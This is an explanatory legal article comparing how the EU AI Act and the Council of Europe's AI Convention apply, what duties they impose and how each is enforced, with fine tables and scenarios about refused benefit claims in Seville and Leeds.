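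Until then, the AI Act does not apply to the sale merely because the buyer is in Norway. It could apply if the employer used the tool's rankings to fill a job at its office in Stockholm, since the output would then be used in the EU. Even after Norway adopts the Act, the parts that EEA rules do not cover may not apply there. MLex's *Norway’s DPA proposes stronger safeguards in AI Law, ban on biometric recognition* (2025) reported that the country's data protection authority wanted Norway to adopt the whole Act, including those parts.

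The Convention would apply to Norway in either case. Under Norway's declaration, the country would have to apply the Convention's principles and obligations to the private employer's use of the tool. It could do this through the planned AI law or, until that takes effect, through existing rules on discrimination and data protection. The employer and the Indian firm would answer to those Norwegian laws, not to the Convention.

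In the English sale, the buyer is a public authority, so Article 3(1)(a) requires the British government to apply the Convention to the authority's use of the tool, although the government can decide which national laws or other measures to use. The AI Act does not apply unless the tool's output is used in the EU. If the buyer were a private British retailer, Article 3(1)(b) would apply instead, and the government could choose between applying the Convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures".

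## What each law requires and how it is enforced

The AI Act gives companies and public bodies detailed duties, and regulators can fine those that break them. The Convention gives governments broader duties. It has no fines, and nobody can take a complaint under it to an international court. Governments that join must provide remedies at home and report to one another on what they have done.

### What the Convention requires

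The Convention's main duties are in Chapters II to VI. Each Party must keep the use of AI consistent with its human rights obligations and protect its democratic institutions, including the independence of its courts. It must also put seven principles into effect: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation.

These principles leave much undefined. Article 8, for example, requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements", including ways to identify AI-generated content, but does not define "adequate". Stoyanova compared the published drafts and found that the early ones gave individuals specific rights, such as a right to human review of decisions. The negotiators had removed these rights by July 2023.

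Articles 14 and 15 deal with remedies. If an AI system could significantly affect human rights, the state must make sure that someone documents how it works and how it is used. People affected must be able to get enough information to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed. They must also be able to complain to a competent authority. Stoyanova objects to the word "significantly", because the right to a remedy in human rights law does not normally depend on how serious the harm was. The objection applies mainly to these duties on information and procedure, because the basic duty to provide remedies for human rights violations has no such threshold. That basic duty goes no further than a Party's existing international obligations.

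Article 16 requires Parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI throughout a system's life. These include keeping records and, where appropriate, testing systems before their first use. Each Party must also assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Convention itself does not ban any uses of AI, and a Party can conclude that no ban is necessary.

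### How the AI Act sorts AI systems

The AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets detailed rules for others and places few duties on the rest. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the changes EU legislators made in July 2026.

| Category | Examples | Main rules | Apply from |
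|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; harmful manipulation | No sale or use in the EU | 2 February 2025 |
| Prohibited (added in 2026) | Sexual deepfakes made without consent; child sexual abuse material | No sale of systems meant for this or lacking reasonable safeguards against it; no use for this purpose | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Hiring, education, migration | Risk management, data quality, records, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
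| High-risk products | AI safety components in medical devices | Largely the same | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI; label content | 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | The models behind chatbots | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | 2 August 2025 |
| Other uses | Spam filters | Almost none, apart from supporting staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 |

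The high-risk rules are the most demanding. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system, and public bodies must usually assess its effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The categories can overlap, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants can be high-risk and also have to identify itself as AI.

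Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents, and loss of control over the AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, and many guides to the Act still give the original date. According to its recitals, the rules were delayed because technical standards were late and some member states had not set up the necessary authorities in time.

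The final text confirms the two dates in the table: 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

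The amendment postponed only part of the Act. The transparency rules still began to apply on 2 August 2026, but providers of existing systems that generate images, audio, video or text had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output.

### What "risk-based" means in each law

In the AI Act, "risk-based" means that legislators decided in advance which uses of AI are risky, such as hiring, whereas the Convention leaves that judgement to each Party. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, Parties are expected to start by assessing the risks in context, including imbalances of power that could widen inequality. One country might then require independent tests of hiring software while another relied on its discrimination law, and both could comply.

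The Convention's first draft had risk levels, including one that would have led to bans, but the drafters soon removed them. Stoyanova argues that this does not necessarily make the treaty less protective than the AI Act, because some systems can avoid the Act's high-risk category. Under Article 6(3), a system on the high-risk list is exempt if it poses no "significant risk of harm", for instance because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". Software that sorts documents in an asylum case might be exempt even if the final decision has serious consequences, because the test concerns the risk from the software itself. The Convention's principles could still cover that software.

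Stoyanova is right that the Convention can reach systems that escape the AI Act's high-risk rules, but this does not make its duties as strong as the Act's. The exemption from the high-risk rules is also limited. A listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and a provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. The Digital Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept both duties. Stoyanova acknowledges that the Convention's thresholds are also vague. A regulator can check whether a company kept the records the AI Act requires, but it would be much harder to show that a government's measures under the Convention were not "appropriate".

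Strzępek (2025), in *Convergence or Divergence*, expected the objects and purposes of the two laws to diverge significantly but found them complementary, describing the Convention as "axiological" (based on values) and the AI Act as "technical". This supports Stoyanova's view that the Convention is general because of the kind of law it is. It does not show that the two laws protect people equally well, because Strzępek did not compare the strength of their duties or their enforcement. The labels also oversimplify, since the AI Act's ban on social scoring is as much a value judgement as anything in the Convention.

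### Enforcing the Convention

Most enforcement of the Convention will take place within each country. Article 26 requires every Party to have at least one oversight body or other mechanism that is independent and impartial and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs. A Party can give this job to an existing body, such as its data protection authority. The first draft called for national supervisory authorities and a procedure that could lead to bans on AI systems, according to Stoyanova, but the drafters dropped the bans in February 2023. The final text does not require the oversight body to have the power to ban systems or impose fines.

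Parties must also report to the Conference of the Parties. Under Article 24, each state must submit its first report within two years of becoming a Party, and the report must cover what the state has done about both public and private AI. The Conference can discuss problems and recommend how to interpret or apply the treaty, but it cannot order a government to change its law.

If two Parties disagree about what the treaty requires, Article 29 directs them to negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice, including the Conference. For example, if Japan thought the EU was failing to control a risky use of AI, it could raise the matter at the Conference once both were Parties. It could take the EU to arbitration only if the EU agreed.

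None of these provisions allows anyone to impose a fine or allows an individual to complain to an international court or committee. A Party may still include fines in the national law it uses to implement the Convention.

### What the European Court of Human Rights can do

The European Court of Human Rights cannot rule that a state has breached the AI Convention. The court's jurisdiction covers the European Convention on Human Rights and its protocols, and the AI Convention does not extend that jurisdiction.

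However, the court can decide cases about AI under the older treaty. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), it found that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights to private life and freedom of expression. Police had used facial recognition to identify him and find him on the Moscow metro.

The court also takes other treaties into account when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, so it could treat the AI Convention as evidence of shared standards. Stoyanova expects the principles to be useful in this way, because human rights law on AI is still developing. But the court can hear cases only against parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, which do not include Canada, Japan or the EU.

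### Enforcing the AI Act

National authorities supervise most AI systems under the AI Act, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those that EU institutions use. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, most systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If a Dutch start-up builds a hiring tool on another company's model, Dutch authorities supervise the tool and the AI Office supervises the model.

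The rules on general-purpose models have applied to providers since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. AI Law Wiki wrongly gives the later date as the start of the providers' duties. The AI Office can demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). In the year before it gained these powers, it received information from providers of the most advanced models and held technical talks with them, according to a European Commission Q&A page. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

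The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office new, detailed powers over the AI systems it supervises. Its officials can enter and seal business premises, and it can charge an uncooperative company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The Office must publish its decisions on breaches, and the company can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

National enforcement is harder to predict. The European Commission warned in its August notice that enforcement would also depend on member states properly designating and funding their authorities, which some had been slow to do.

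### The fines

Article 99 of the AI Act sets three levels of maximum fine, and Article 101 sets a separate maximum for providers of general-purpose models:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most duties for high-risk systems and transparency | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information given to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |
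| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |

For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two figures, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €140 million for a prohibited practice. Under Article 99, the lower figure is the limit for small and medium-sized businesses.

The Digital Omnibus partly extended this protection to "small mid-caps", firms just above that size. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now faces a maximum fine of €3 million for breaking a high-risk rule, instead of €15 million. The maximum for a prohibited practice is still €35 million, because the change does not cover the top level of fines.

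### Why the treaty does not carry these fines

The online guide *EU Global AI Treaty Enforcement* (Legal Tech Research Desk, 2026) warns that "treaty violations pursued through the EU framework" can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Those fines come from the AI Act, and a regulator must show that a company broke the Act to impose one. It could impose the same fine if the Convention did not exist. A Canadian company that operates only in Canada would not face these fines even if Canada ratified the Convention.

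The guide is right that the two laws are separate and that the Conference of the Parties does not impose fines. Its mistake probably comes from the EU's plan to implement the Convention through the AI Act, but that plan does not make a company's breach of the Act a breach of the Convention.

The guide makes other errors. It is dated 15 March 2026 and describes the treaty as already in force, but the first ratification came two months later. It also says the Conference issued "binding guidance" that January. The Conference cannot meet until the treaty is in force, and its recommendations will not be binding.

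### A refused benefit claim under each law

If a city council refuses a woman housing benefit because its AI system wrongly assessed her as ineligible, her options depend on where she lives.

If she lives in Seville, the AI Act applies. Its high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules for access to essential services start on 2 December 2027. From then on, the council must tell her that it uses such a system. Article 86 also entitles her to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but the article covers only high-risk systems, so she probably cannot rely on it before the high-risk rules apply. If the council already had the system by then and its design has not changed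 significantly, she may have to wait until August 2030.

She can also complain to the Spanish authority that supervises such systems. The authority can investigate and order changes, but it cannot award her the benefit, and Spanish law determines whether it can fine a public body. To get the refusal overturned, she has to appeal through Spain's ordinary administrative procedures and courts, where she could use the explanation as evidence. Until the high-risk rules apply, she can rely on Spanish law and on EU data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions. If the system marked her down for unrelated social behaviour, it may also break the ban on social scoring, which already applies. The Convention gives her no separate claim.

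If a woman in Leeds is refused a welfare benefit through the use of AI, the AI Act does not normally apply. The Convention's explanatory report names the distribution of welfare benefits as a use of AI that could lead to human rights violations. If the Convention is in force and the United Kingdom has ratified it, the British government must make sure that she can get enough information to contest the refusal and can complain to a competent authority.

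She would ask the council to reconsider and then appeal to an independent tribunal, which could overturn the refusal. She would rely on British benefits, equality and data protection law, because British courts do not directly enforce a treaty that Parliament has not written into national law. If British law fell short of the Convention, another Party could raise the problem with the government, but she could not take a case to the Conference herself.

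After exhausting her appeals in the British courts, she could apply to the European Court of Human Rights. She would have to show a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights, such as discrimination or an unfair hearing, and the court could award her compensation if she won. The woman in Seville could do the same after exhausting her appeals in the Spanish courts, because Spain is also bound by that treaty.
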